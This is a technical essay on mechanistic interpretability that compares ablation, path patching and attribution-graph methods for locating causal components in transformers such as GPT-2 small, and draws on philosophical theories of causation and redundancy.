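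Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that most replacements do two kinds of damage. They delete information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to study, and they may also insert misleading information, which the authors call spoofing. A value from another prompt may make later layers treat the sentence as a different one, or confront them with a combination they never met in training. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones on average:

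$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, C = a),\, M(x)\big) \right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the new prediction is from it. On the sentences about names, for the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, this constant caused 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. Since the constant, like zero and the mean, carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from those two to spoofing. That is a good reason to distrust a large effect from zero ablation in this model. It doesn't make the constant the correct alternative for a single run, because its value depends on which other prompts the researcher averaged over.

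More recent comparisons find that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters a great deal in some models and hardly at all in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the accuracy lost under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.541 for GPT-2. This is probably because average activations are very close to zero in those five families, which makes the two replacements almost the same, but often are not in GPT-2. The difference matters for research on redundant heads, much of which uses GPT-2. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B had similar effects under both methods. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, compared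 with about 6 for five random heads.

In a newer model, replacing neurons' values with those from other prompts can still give different results from using zero or the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ablations of the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points with values from contrasting prompts, 8.5 with zero and 6.2 with the mean. With all three replacements, accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point. The same tasks depended on these neurons whichever replacement was used, but the measured size of that dependence varied by a factor of about three.

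### Removing a signal and inserting it

All the tests so far start from a normal run and take something away. Another test starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, where the model does not give the original answer, and inserts a component's output from the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda call removal noising and insertion denoising. Noising tests whether the component's signal was needed, given everything else in the normal run, while denoising tests whether the signal is enough to bring the original answer back, given everything else in the corrupted run.

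The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda show why, using a component $C$ that receives signals from $A$ and $B$. In an AND arrangement $C$ needs both signals, and in an OR arrangement either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which $C$ sums its inputs. The table assumes that $A$ and $B$ are both active in the normal run and, in the ADDER, equally strong.

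| Arrangement | Remove $A$ | Remove $A$ and $B$ | Insert $A$ | Insert $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect lost | Effect lost | No change | Effect restored |
| OR | No change | Effect lost | Effect restored | Effect restored |
| ADDER | Half lost | Effect lost | Half restored | Effect restored |

Removing components one at a time identifies both members of an AND pair but neither member of an OR pair, because either member of an OR pair is enough to produce the effect alone. The same is true of two soldiers in the firing squad, where the prisoner still dies if one of them doesn't shoot. Inserting components one at a time identifies both members of an OR pair but neither member of an AND pair.

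A backup that is inactive in the normal run gives a different pattern. Suppose $A$ supplies the signal and $B$ would supply it only if $A$ failed. Removing either one alone leaves the effect unchanged, as in the OR arrangement. But inserting $A$'s output from the normal run restores the effect, while inserting $B$'s does not, because $B$ wrote nothing useful in that run. The insertion test can therefore distinguish preemption from symmetric overdetermination when single removals cannot.

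A successful insertion is also easy to misread. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, inserting the neuron's output restores "Prize", but inserting the head's output does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The head is necessary all the same, since removing it breaks the completion. Inserting the neuron's output works without inserting the head's because the neuron's output was saved from the normal run, where the head had already copied "Nobel".

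*PatchLens* (2026), a tool that brings such methods to non-experts, advises that if inserting a signal leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". This can be wrong in an AND arrangement, where the component may have held half of the relevant information and the output stayed the same because the other half was missing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small. With $x$ as the normal prompt, $x'$ as the corrupted one, and $C(x)$ as what the component writes on $x$, the two effects are

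$$\text{removal} = Y(x) - Y(x;\, C = C(x')), \qquad \text{insertion} = Y(x';\, C = C(x)) - Y(x')$$

Removing head 9.9 reduced the right name's lead by 0.294 logits, but inserting its output increased the lead by 2.575, the largest insertion effect of any head. Its signal is nearly enough on its own to put the right name well ahead, yet a normal run barely depends on it. This is roughly what an OR arrangement would produce. Earlier heads that help detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern. Removing them does noticeable damage, but inserting their outputs into a prompt with no repeated name has almost no effect, as expected if their signals work only together with others.

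The difference between the two effects measures how much a head's influence depends on the state of everything else. It is zero if later layers simply add the head's influence to that of everything else, and small when the two prompts are very similar. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the rankings by removal and by insertion correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, and at 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15, so a head's rank on one test did little to predict its rank on the other.

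Chen and colleagues use the disagreement between the tests to classify connections between components. They label a connection AND if only a search by removal finds it, OR if only a search by insertion finds it, and ADDER if both searches find it. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, removing one OR connection did very little, and removing a second ADDER connection clearly added to the damage. OR connections nearly always came from heads with the same function, while AND connections tended to join different functions.

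The labels are less secure than these results suggest. If one search returns many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabeled, so Chen and colleagues make the two searches return about the same number. The share of each type also varies with the search method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two heads that write against the right name have a higher removal effect than insertion effect, like the heads that detect repetition, but in their case this is because other heads partly counteract the harm they do. Two-valued gates help show what the tests can miss, but a network of continuous quantities contains relationships that fit none of these gates.

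### What no change means

Suppose a researcher removes a head and the output stays the same. The output then did not depend on that head alone, given that replacement. It is tempting to go further and say that the head was doing nothing, but several quite different situations produce the same result:

- The head was idle, and nothing would ever have called on it.
- The head was idle but stood ready as a backup.
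- The head supplied the signal, and another head supplied it too.
- The head supplied the signal, and later components made up for its loss.
- The head wrote something that mattered, and the replacement contained the same thing.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the last possibility with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging values between the prompts reveals components that distinguish the two politicians. It cannot reveal the components that establish the answer is a country, because those write much the same thing on both prompts. The exchange barely changes their values, so finding no effect does not show that they make no difference to the answer.

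More measurements on the unaltered model do not always help. Gong and colleagues prove that two components can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same zero effect when removed alone, even though one is a backup and the other is irrelevant. No score based on those three quantities can distinguish them. The difference appears only after the component that the backup replaces is removed.

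How often this matters is uncertain. Mueller argues that tests of single components will systematically miss redundant causes, and he expects redundancy to be common in neural networks. But he also notes that several causes of the same effect usually add up in a network, so each has a measurable effect. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Chen and colleagues' OR connections are candidates, but their method tests whether the connections can replace one another. Showing overdetermination would also require evidence that each connection carried a sufficient signal in the same run.

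### Dependence on sets of components

If removing either $A$ or $B$ changes nothing and removing both destroys the answer, the answer depended on the pair. The effect of removing a pair is

$$\mathrm{TE}(\{A, B\}) = \mathrm{TE}(A) + \mathrm{TE}(B) + I(A, B)$$

where $I$ is the interaction between them. It is zero for an ADDER, positive for an OR pair, and negative for an AND pair, since in an AND arrangement the second removal has nothing left to destroy. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers together with eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

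Papers use the word "redundant" inconsistently for these interactions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), on heads involved in sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), applies it to pairs whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Removing heads 22.10 and 22.11 together shifted the output probabilities by 0.004 on the paper's measure, while their separate effects summed to 0.019. The two effects seem to have partly cancelled. An OR pair would have a joint effect larger than the sum. The heads don't fit an AND pair either, because at least one must have had an effect of 0.0095 or more alone, and removing the other as well reduced that effect.

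The number of runs needed to test sets of components grows quickly with the size of the sets. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Each set requires its own run on every prompt, so testing all triples on 1,000 prompts would take nearly half a billion runs. Finding the three name movers together with their eight backups by brute force would mean testing sets of eleven. Qwen3 4B, still small by current standards, has 1,188 heads and MLP layers in total, which form about 279 million triples.

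Researchers can test every pair if they first narrow down the candidates. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 45 pairs among ten heads that earlier work had linked to the task with the names. Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 had little effect when removed singly but clear effects when removed in pairs. This supports testing sets of heads, although it relies on someone having already chosen the right ten.

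Mueller suggests greedy search, which tests components one at a time and never revisits a decision. It takes much less computation, but its result can depend on the order of testing. In an OR pair, removing $A$ first changes nothing, so the search discards $A$. Removing $B$ then changes the answer, so the search keeps $B$. If it had started with $B$, it would have kept $A$ instead. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports this kind of variation in ACDC, a widely used program that works backwards from the output and discards connections whose removal changes little. Changing only the order in which ACDC tested heads within a layer led to substantially different circuits, the sets of components and connections it identified as responsible for the task.

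Gong and colleagues avoid both brute force and dependence on order by starting from a set $S$ that the researcher already knows. Their method, CoAx, measures how much the output changes when each remaining head $u$ is removed, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ already gone, and scores the head by the growth:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{size of effect of } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{size of effect of } u \text{ with } S$$

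With the three name movers as $S$, this requires 284 runs per prompt. A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary removal of single heads and 50% for guessing. Replacing the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The method cannot help if nobody knows which heads to put in $S$.

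The list of known backups is itself open to question, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight, heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.2 fits the label much better, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the name movers are removed. Some of the disagreement may come from the replacement values, as Gong and colleagues set heads to zero while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from other prompts. Outside this well-studied circuit, CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.123.

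Another kind of search looks for a small set of components that can produce the answer with the rest of the model switched off. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), searches from two starting points succeeded on 89% and 85% of predictions, and on the predictions compared, both typically ended with six components. But they often found different sets, and about a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. If two separate sets can each produce the same token, there is no unique sufficient set of the kind that Hall's definition of production starts from. The sizes are upper bounds, since the search does not prove that a smaller set would fail. The search also requires the right answer in advance.

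One also can't assume that removing more components does more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the circuit for the task, which reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits. Removing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone. A search that rules out larger sets based on results from smaller ones can therefore err in either direction.

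Removing a large set of components may also cause damage that isn't specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared each set with a random one containing the same number of heads and MLP layers. On most of six tasks, removing the components that the model regularly used did more harm, under both zero and mean ablation. But with one of their two methods for finding the components, the damage was mostly not specific to the task. Removing the set for a different task lowered accuracy by almost as much, on average within 0.7 percentage points. The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

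## Testing production by tracing the signal

Ablation compares the actual run with a counterfactual one, but production concerns only the actual run. A test for production should therefore start from what each component wrote and follow that to the output. Psillos, in *What is Causation?*, describes the main idea of production theories as a local mechanism that connects cause and effect. When Suzy breaks the bottle, the mechanism is the flying rock. A transformer contains only numbers, so we first need to define what it means for one component to carry a signal to another.

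### Causation as transfer

Bertrand Russell proposed in 1948 that a causal process is a persisting series of events in which we can infer some events from others, whatever is happening elsewhere. Wesley Salmon objected that this wrongly includes a spot of light sweeping across a wall. We can predict where the spot will be next, but its position at one moment doesn't affect its position at the next, because each patch of light comes separately from the lamp.

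Salmon suggested in 1984 that a causal process can carry a mark. A scratch on a baseball stays on the baseball, but a red filter held against a wall colours a moving spot of light only at that place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes cases this test gets wrong. For example, if a passenger holds a flag out of a car window, the car's shadow carries the flag's shape along the road, so the shadow passes the test even though it is not a causal process.

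Phil Dowe offered a replacement in *Wesley Salmon’s Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). A conserved quantity is one whose total stays constant, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe defends a version in which a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has such a quantity, and a causal interaction is a meeting of two paths at which the objects exchange some of it. A thrown rock breaks a window because the rock carries momentum from the hand and transfers some of it to the glass.

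Salmon came to accept most of this but wanted a stricter condition. In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) says that a process transmits a conserved quantity between two points if it has the same amount of that quantity at both points and at every stage in between, without any interactions that exchange the quantity. The spot of light fails this test because the lamp has to keep supplying its energy. Dowe also rules out the spot, but because he thinks the energy belongs to the patches of wall and the spot has none.

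Mueller finds the transfer theory appealing but leaves open what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. For older networks that pass a state vector from one word to the next, he suggests that the quantity could be related to that vector, which components write to and erase from.

### What a transformer might conserve

One candidate is the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. After head 9.9 writes its output at the last token, that vector remains in the sum through layers 10 and 11 without anything renewing it, which is very close to Salmon's condition. Suppose a researcher can read "Mary" from the stream after layers 9, 10 and 11. One head may have written it once, like a thrown rock, or a different head may have written it at each layer while other components cancelled the previous copy, which is more like the lamp and the spot. The stream could look the same in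 both cases, but the components' separate outputs would differ.

The comparison with physics fails once another component reads the signal. When two billiard balls collide, one gains the momentum that the other loses. A head that copies "Mary" from one position to another removes nothing from the first position, so the signal is then in both places. The component outputs always add up to the residual stream, but no total stays constant from layer to layer.

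The exact split also stops at the first nonlinear step. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 3, and then outputs the excess. Two heads each add 2 to its input, so it outputs 1. Either head alone would have left it at zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, keep their account exact at such steps by adding a correction for whatever the separate parts leave out. For a function $f$ with inputs $a$ and $b$, this amounts to

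$$f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b) + \big[f(a+b) - f(a) - f(b)\big]$$

In the example, the first two terms are zero and the correction is 1. The split is exact, but it assigns none of the output to either head. Chen, Yang and colleagues divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms, two of which are corrections like this.

The other candidate is a score that a researcher passes backwards through the network. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a method originally designed for image classifiers, the researcher starts with the output score and divides it among the components that fed into it, then among the components that fed into those, and so on back to the input. In the basic rule, if $z_{ij}$ is what component $i$ adds to the input of component $j$, the relevance $R_i$ is

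$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

The total relevance is the same at every layer because the researcher chose fractions that add up to one for each $j$. Other rules conserve the total equally well but divide it differently. For example, when an attention weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 5 to give 3, one rule assigns all 3 units of relevance to the value and another assigns 1.5 to the value and 1.5 to the weight, so whether the weight counts as contributing depends on the rule.

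The philosopher John Norton anticipated this problem for physical theories, warning that if we are too permissive about what counts as conserved, we can construct "artificial conserved quantities specially tailored to make any chosen process come out as causal". Relevance scores may still be useful for finding components to investigate, but the fact that they are conserved is not evidence that anything passed from one component to another. The sum in the residual stream is different because the network itself computes it and calculates the logits from it.

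Neither candidate is a conserved quantity in the physical sense. Perhaps a transformer does not need one. Kistler points out that "carry" and "propagate" are themselves causal words, and suggests explaining them through the laws that govern how quantities spread. In a network, the equations can play the part of those laws. A component then carries a signal to a later one if it wrote a vector in the actual run, that vector was still in the stream when the later component read it, and the later component's weights turned it into part of what that component wrote. None of these philosophers states this criterion, but it keeps the idea of a connected process and drops the demand for conservation. (Hall's own definition of production relies on sufficiency and does not mention transfer.)

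### Direct contribution and direct effect

The last step to the output is the easiest to trace. Direct logit attribution does this by reading each component's direct contribution from the unaltered run. For the lead of "Mary" over "John", the relevant direction is the difference between the two tokens' fixed vectors, $w = w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$, and the direct contribution of component $C$ at the last token is

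$$\mathrm{DC}(C) = \frac{C(x) \cdot w}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $C(x)$ is what the component wrote on prompt $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ is the normalisation factor in that run. When McGrath and colleagues apply the method to a single token, they first subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, which removes any amount that all the logits share. With the difference between two logits, shared amounts cancel anyway.

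The direct effect compares two runs. It replaces the component's output with $c'$ and holds every other component at its original value:

$$\mathrm{DE}(C) = Y(x) - Y(x;\, C = c',\ \text{all others as on } x)$$

If $\sigma$ also keeps its original value, everything except the replaced output cancels:

$$\mathrm{DE}(C) = \frac{\big(C(x) - c'\big) \cdot w}{\sigma(x)}$$

The direct effect is the direct contribution minus whatever the replacement would have contributed. The two are equal when the replacement favours neither name, which is always the case under zero ablation. If a head directly contributes 1.2 logits and its average output would contribute 0.2, its direct effect under mean ablation is 1.0. McGrath and colleagues subtract the original run from the altered one, so in their equations the direct effect of a zero ablation has the same size as the direct contribution but the opposite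 sign.

Holding the normalisation factor fixed can substantially change the measured effect of removing a component. Suppose the final stream has just two numbers, 6 and 8, and $w$ is (1, 1). In the models that McGrath and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the stream, which here is 7.07, so the lead is 14 / 7.07 = 1.98. If we remove a head that wrote the 6 and keep $\sigma$ fixed, the lead falls by 0.85, which is exactly the head's direct contribution. If we let the network recompute $\sigma$, it shrinks to 5.66 and the lead falls by only 0.57. The fall is a third smaller because the remaining 8 is divided by a smaller number, even though every other component wrote exactly what it wrote before.

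Keeping the original $\sigma$ is right for a question about production, because the actual run divided by that number. However, it hides a component's influence on $\sigma$ itself. A component that writes a long vector favouring no name has a direct contribution of zero, even though it can shrink the lead by making $\sigma$ larger.

Direct effects can also show contributions that total effects miss. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair, setting $x$ to zero had no total effect on $y$ because $f$ compensated. If we hold $f$ at its original value of zero while setting $x$ to zero, $y$ falls from 3 to 0, so the direct effect is 3, the amount $x$ supplied before the intervention.

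A large direct contribution is strong evidence for the last link in a chain of production, but it doesn't show where the component got its signal. Measuring direct contributions also misses every component whose signal reaches the output through other components. For example, anything written at the position of "Mary" has a direct contribution of zero at the end of the prompt, because only a head can move it there. In their 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large total effects, though those layers had almost no direct effect. To trace their part in the answer, we need to follow the links between components.

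### Changing one path at a time

Path patching tests such links by intervention. Wang and colleagues used it to find the circuit for the sentences about names, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) turned it into a general method for testing claims about sets of paths. To find out whether head 8.6 affects the answer by changing where name mover 9.9 reads, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on the Mary sentence and save the output of every head.
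2. Run it on a sentence with three unrelated names and save what head 8.6 writes there.
3. Run the Mary sentence again with the replacement output for head 8.6 and every other head held at its value from step 1. Save the query that head 9.9 now computes.
4. Run the Mary sentence once more, changing only the query of head 9.9 to the saved one, and let everything after that head respond.
5. Compare the lead of "Mary" with the lead in the first run.

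Step 3 stops the change from reaching head 9.9 through other heads. In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLP layers in between can still respond, so a direct path can pass through MLP layers but not through other heads.

Path patching tests dependence along a path. The result is what the lead would have been if head 9.9 had received the changed vector from step 3 and the rest of its input had stayed the same. Head 9.9 never received that vector in the actual run, so path patching does not follow a signal that occurred, despite its name. The method resembles Salmon's early idea of putting a mark on a process at one point and looking for it further along.

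If every receiving component only added up its inputs, testing dependence along a path would give the same answer as reading what the path carried. The table shows three possible receivers, each getting a signal of 2 from $a$ and another of 2 from $b$. The path effect is the drop in the receiver's output when one signal is set to zero.

| Receiver | Output in the actual run | Path effect of $a$ | Path effect of $b$ |
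|---|---|---|---|
| Adds its inputs | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs only the excess over 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds its inputs up to a maximum of 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold, each path effect equals the receiver's whole output, so the two add up to twice that output. With the maximum, both path effects are zero even though both signals arrived. This is the same problem as in the firing squad example, but at a single connection. Holding other heads at their original values prevents a later backup head from compensating, but it doesn't help when two heads send duplicate signals to the same receiver.

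At the last step, with $\sigma$ fixed, the receiver adds its inputs, so the direct effect of a zero ablation matches the direct contribution. Earlier in the network, a path effect and a written contribution are different quantities. A large path effect shows that the receiver's behaviour depended on the sender's signal, but the sender may have supplied something even if the path effect is zero.

### Reading the routes from a single run

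Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace backwards from the output without changing anything in the network. Wherever the network adds vectors, they score each vector by how close it is to the sum, scale the scores so they total one, and discard connections that score below a threshold. Mueller objects that similarity is only a proxy for importance and may not identify the connections the network uses.

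A small example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose one component writes (10, 0) and another writes (0, 1), so the sum is (10, 1). If we measure distance by adding up absolute differences, as Ferrando and Voita do, the components score 91% and 9%. But if the next component reads only the second number, everything it uses came from the component that scored 9%. A vector can make up most of the stream without any later component reading it. The scores' total of one is another quantity that is conserved only because the method's rules require it.

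Attribution graphs take the receiver's weights into account. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* and applied them to a language model with 18 layers. Most of the method deals with MLP layers, whose nonlinear neurons would otherwise prevent an exact split. The steps are roughly these:

1. Train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers that imitates their outputs with a large number of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each one responds to something a person can recognise, such as words in the plural.
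2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, and the error, which is the difference between what each MLP layer wrote and what the transcoder would have written.
3. Build a replacement model in which the transcoder stands in for the MLP layers, adding the recorded errors back and fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
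4. For each active feature, and for the logits of interest, divide the input into contributions from earlier features, errors and token embeddings.
5. Remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph.

With the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, the input to a target $t$ is a plain sum, apart from constant terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{errors} + \text{embeddings}$$

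Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is its linear influence on the target. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ as the weight of one connection. If a feature has an activation of 2 and an influence of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the target's input. The calculation is the same as direct logit attribution, but applied to targets throughout the network. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, the weights are called direct effects. The name is accurate for a plain sum, because setting a feature to zero while holding the others fixed would remove exactly its contribution.

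The replacement model gives the same output as the original because adding the errors corrects any difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the prompt on which the researcher recorded them. Matching the output of each layer also doesn't guarantee that the replacement computes it in the same way. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can read at one layer and write to several later ones. If three MLP layers in the original model each strengthened a signal in turn, the graph might show one feature writing all three amounts at once. The amounts could be right even though the graph shows the wrong sequence of steps.

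Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits, a result Willison highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. More recent versions of the method use different units. *ADAG* (2026) traces the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids the transcoder and its errors. It leaves the ordinary run intact and linearises only the backward calculation that assigns credit to each neuron. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer from documents they have retrieved. It combines contributions by token position, so that the graph connects words in the documents to words in the answer.

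The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it computes | What it holds fixed | Does it change the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | How much of a logit each component supplied | The normalisation factor | No |
| Path patching | How the output would differ if one path carried something else | Other heads, while the change travels to the receiver | Yes |
| Information flow routes | How close each vector is to the sum it joins | Nothing, since it only compares recorded vectors | No |
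| Attribution graphs | How much each feature, error and embedding adds to later features and logits | Attention patterns, normalisation factors and errors | No, but most versions replace the MLP layers |

Of the four methods, only path patching measures dependence by intervening. The others take measurements from the actual run, and how well these support a claim of production depends on whether they correspond to steps the network took. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out whatever caused the heads to attend where they did.

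### Chaining the links

Each of these methods deals with short links, which seem natural to join into chains. If head A fed head B and head B fed the answer, head A seems to have helped produce the answer. Hall holds that this inference is valid for production but not for dependence.

Mueller illustrates the problem with dependence using an example he credits to Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. Yet the survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger.

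The example doesn't count against production. Light from the boulder reached the hiker's eyes and made the hiker duck, so the boulder helped produce the ducking. But ducking only stopped the boulder from hitting the hiker. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, but ducking didn't produce it, so there is no chain of production from the boulder to the survival.

Mueller expects dependence in neural networks to be mostly non-transitive as well. He draws on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who gives two conditions that together are sufficient for dependence to be transitive along a chain from $A$ through $B$ to $C$. For each value $B$ can take, some value of $A$ must bring it about, and every path from $A$ to $C$ must pass through $B$. A single head or neuron is unlikely to meet either condition, because many components help determine its value and the residual stream offers routes around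 it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer lies on every path, but knowing only that the signal went through it explains little. Mueller therefore advises treating each connection in a circuit as local and remaining agnostic about components that it does not directly join. When a researcher has patched an entire path, Mueller would treat that path as a single cause, but he warns that its effect through a second path may again fail to be transitive.

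The difficulty remains if we use signed numbers instead of yes-or-no causes. Suppose feature $A$ adds 1 to feature $B$, which adds 1 to a logit, while $A$ also drives feature $D$, which subtracts 1 from the same logit. The logit depends on $B$ and $B$ depends on $A$, but changing $A$ doesn't change the logit. A graph of contributions shows both routes, one carrying +1 and the other −1, so we can say that a signal passed from $A$ along each route even though the net effect is zero.

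Tracing what components wrote also has a chaining problem, which philosophers discovered in the transfer theory. Suppose someone puts chalk on a white billiard ball, which then knocks the black one into a pocket. A series of processes and interactions connects the chalk to the black ball's sinking, but, as James Woodward pointed out, the chalk did not cause it to sink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowe responds by following particular quantities instead of whole objects. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and then hits another ball, the charge is not a cause of the collision, because no interaction connects the ball's charge to its momentum.

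Heads can behave like the chalked ball. Suppose head B writes a vector with two parts, a name that it got from head A and a marker of word order that it got elsewhere. A later head C reads only the marker. Head A contributed to what B wrote, and B contributed to what C wrote, but nothing from A reached C. Joining the arrow from A to B with the arrow from B to C would wrongly show A contributing to C's output, even if both arrows are correct. To establish production across several steps, a researcher has to follow the vector that A wrote through the weights of B and then those of C. Attribution graphs reduce this problem because a feature is a narrower unit than a head, but the problem would return if a feature combined two kinds of information.

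Researchers can also lose the early part of a chain by keeping only components that measurably change the output. In Mueller's example, Marks and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue a numbered list, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They found two mechanisms that work together. One copies earlier patterns from the text, and the other promotes the next item in an ordered series. The second mechanism centres on an attention feature in layer 3, but their circuit had no connections leading into this feature, so it didn't show what activated it.

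Mueller ran the same search but changed the target from the model's output to the activation of the layer 3 feature. This time the search found two chains of features. In the first, features in layer 0 detected particular numbers, features in layer 1 detected sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detected increasing sequences. The second went from features for commas, to features for commas inside lists of numbers, to features for both the commas and the items in such lists. These early features help explain how the model recognises a series, but the first search had left them out because it kept only features that measurably affected the output.

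The case is a single anecdote, as Mueller says, and he interpreted the features by hand. The search also relied on counterfactual effects, so it shows that the layer 3 feature depended on the earlier ones, which is weaker than showing what they supplied in a given run. The case still shows that a component's effect on the output is a poor test of whether it belongs in a chain. Including every local connection can also bring in irrelevant features. Mueller's search returned features for a particular style of numbered citation, which probably reflected the texts he used more than any general ability to count. He recommends using more varied texts to filter these out.

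### Limits of tracing

The result of a trace depends on the units chosen. For the same prompt, a graph of heads, a graph of neurons and a graph of transcoder features may contain different chains. This need not mean that one of them is wrong, since they may describe the network at different levels, as with Hall's AND gate. But the choice of units can also introduce errors. If two components both contribute to a transcoder feature that the original network doesn't compute, the graph may join signals that the network never combines.

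Error terms also limit how far a trace can go. In an attribution graph, an error can contribute to later features, but no connections lead into it, because it represents whatever the transcoder failed to explain. If much of a logit comes from errors, that part can't be traced further back. The totals still add up exactly, even when the graph leaves most of the answer unexplained. For this reason, *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to models that generate images, keeps errors as separate points in the graph. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one place and one step of the generation, not a whole image.

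Tracing the signal can also find too many causes. Kistler discusses the objection that a transfer theory would make nearly everything a cause of nearly everything else, since nearby events constantly exchange light. One reply is that these causal claims are true but usually not worth mentioning. In GPT-2 small, every head and MLP layer writes to the last token, and almost all will raise or lower the lead of "Mary" at least slightly. Researchers therefore have to set a cut-off. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* considers only the 7,500 most influential features when it builds a graph, and *ADAG* keeps neurons whose scores exceed a chosen fraction of the target. Such limits keep a graph readable, but they could exclude a signal that many weak features carry together.

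Finally, a component can write a signal that nothing later reads. A head might copy "Mary" to a position that no later head attends to, or write it in a direction that later weights ignore. Someone who looks only at the head's output will see the name and may conclude that the head helped produce the answer. Tracing back from the model's output avoids this mistake as long as each step uses the receiver's weights, because an unread signal then gets a contribution of zero.

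## Redundant attention heads: duplicates, backups and partial contributors

Other attention heads send a signal that reaches the output, yet removing them barely changes the output. Researchers usually attribute this to redundancy, but the term covers several arrangements, and heads that look alike under ablation may have played quite different roles in producing the output.

In symmetric overdetermination, two or more heads supply the signal at once and each would have been enough alone, like the soldiers in the firing squad. These heads are duplicates, and all of them helped produce the effect. In preemption, a main head supplies the signal, and a backup head would have supplied it if the main head had not, so only the main head is a producer. In additive contribution, each head supplies part of the effect. These partial contributors are all producers, and the effect also depends on each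 of them, because removing any one makes it smaller. Mueller draws much the same contrast for neural networks but doesn't use the notion of production.

### Two toy networks

Suppose heads A and B each write 1, and the output is their sum but can't exceed 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Call this the capped network. In the standby network, A also writes 1, but B reads what A wrote and supplies only what is missing:

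$$b = 1 - a, \qquad y = a + b$$

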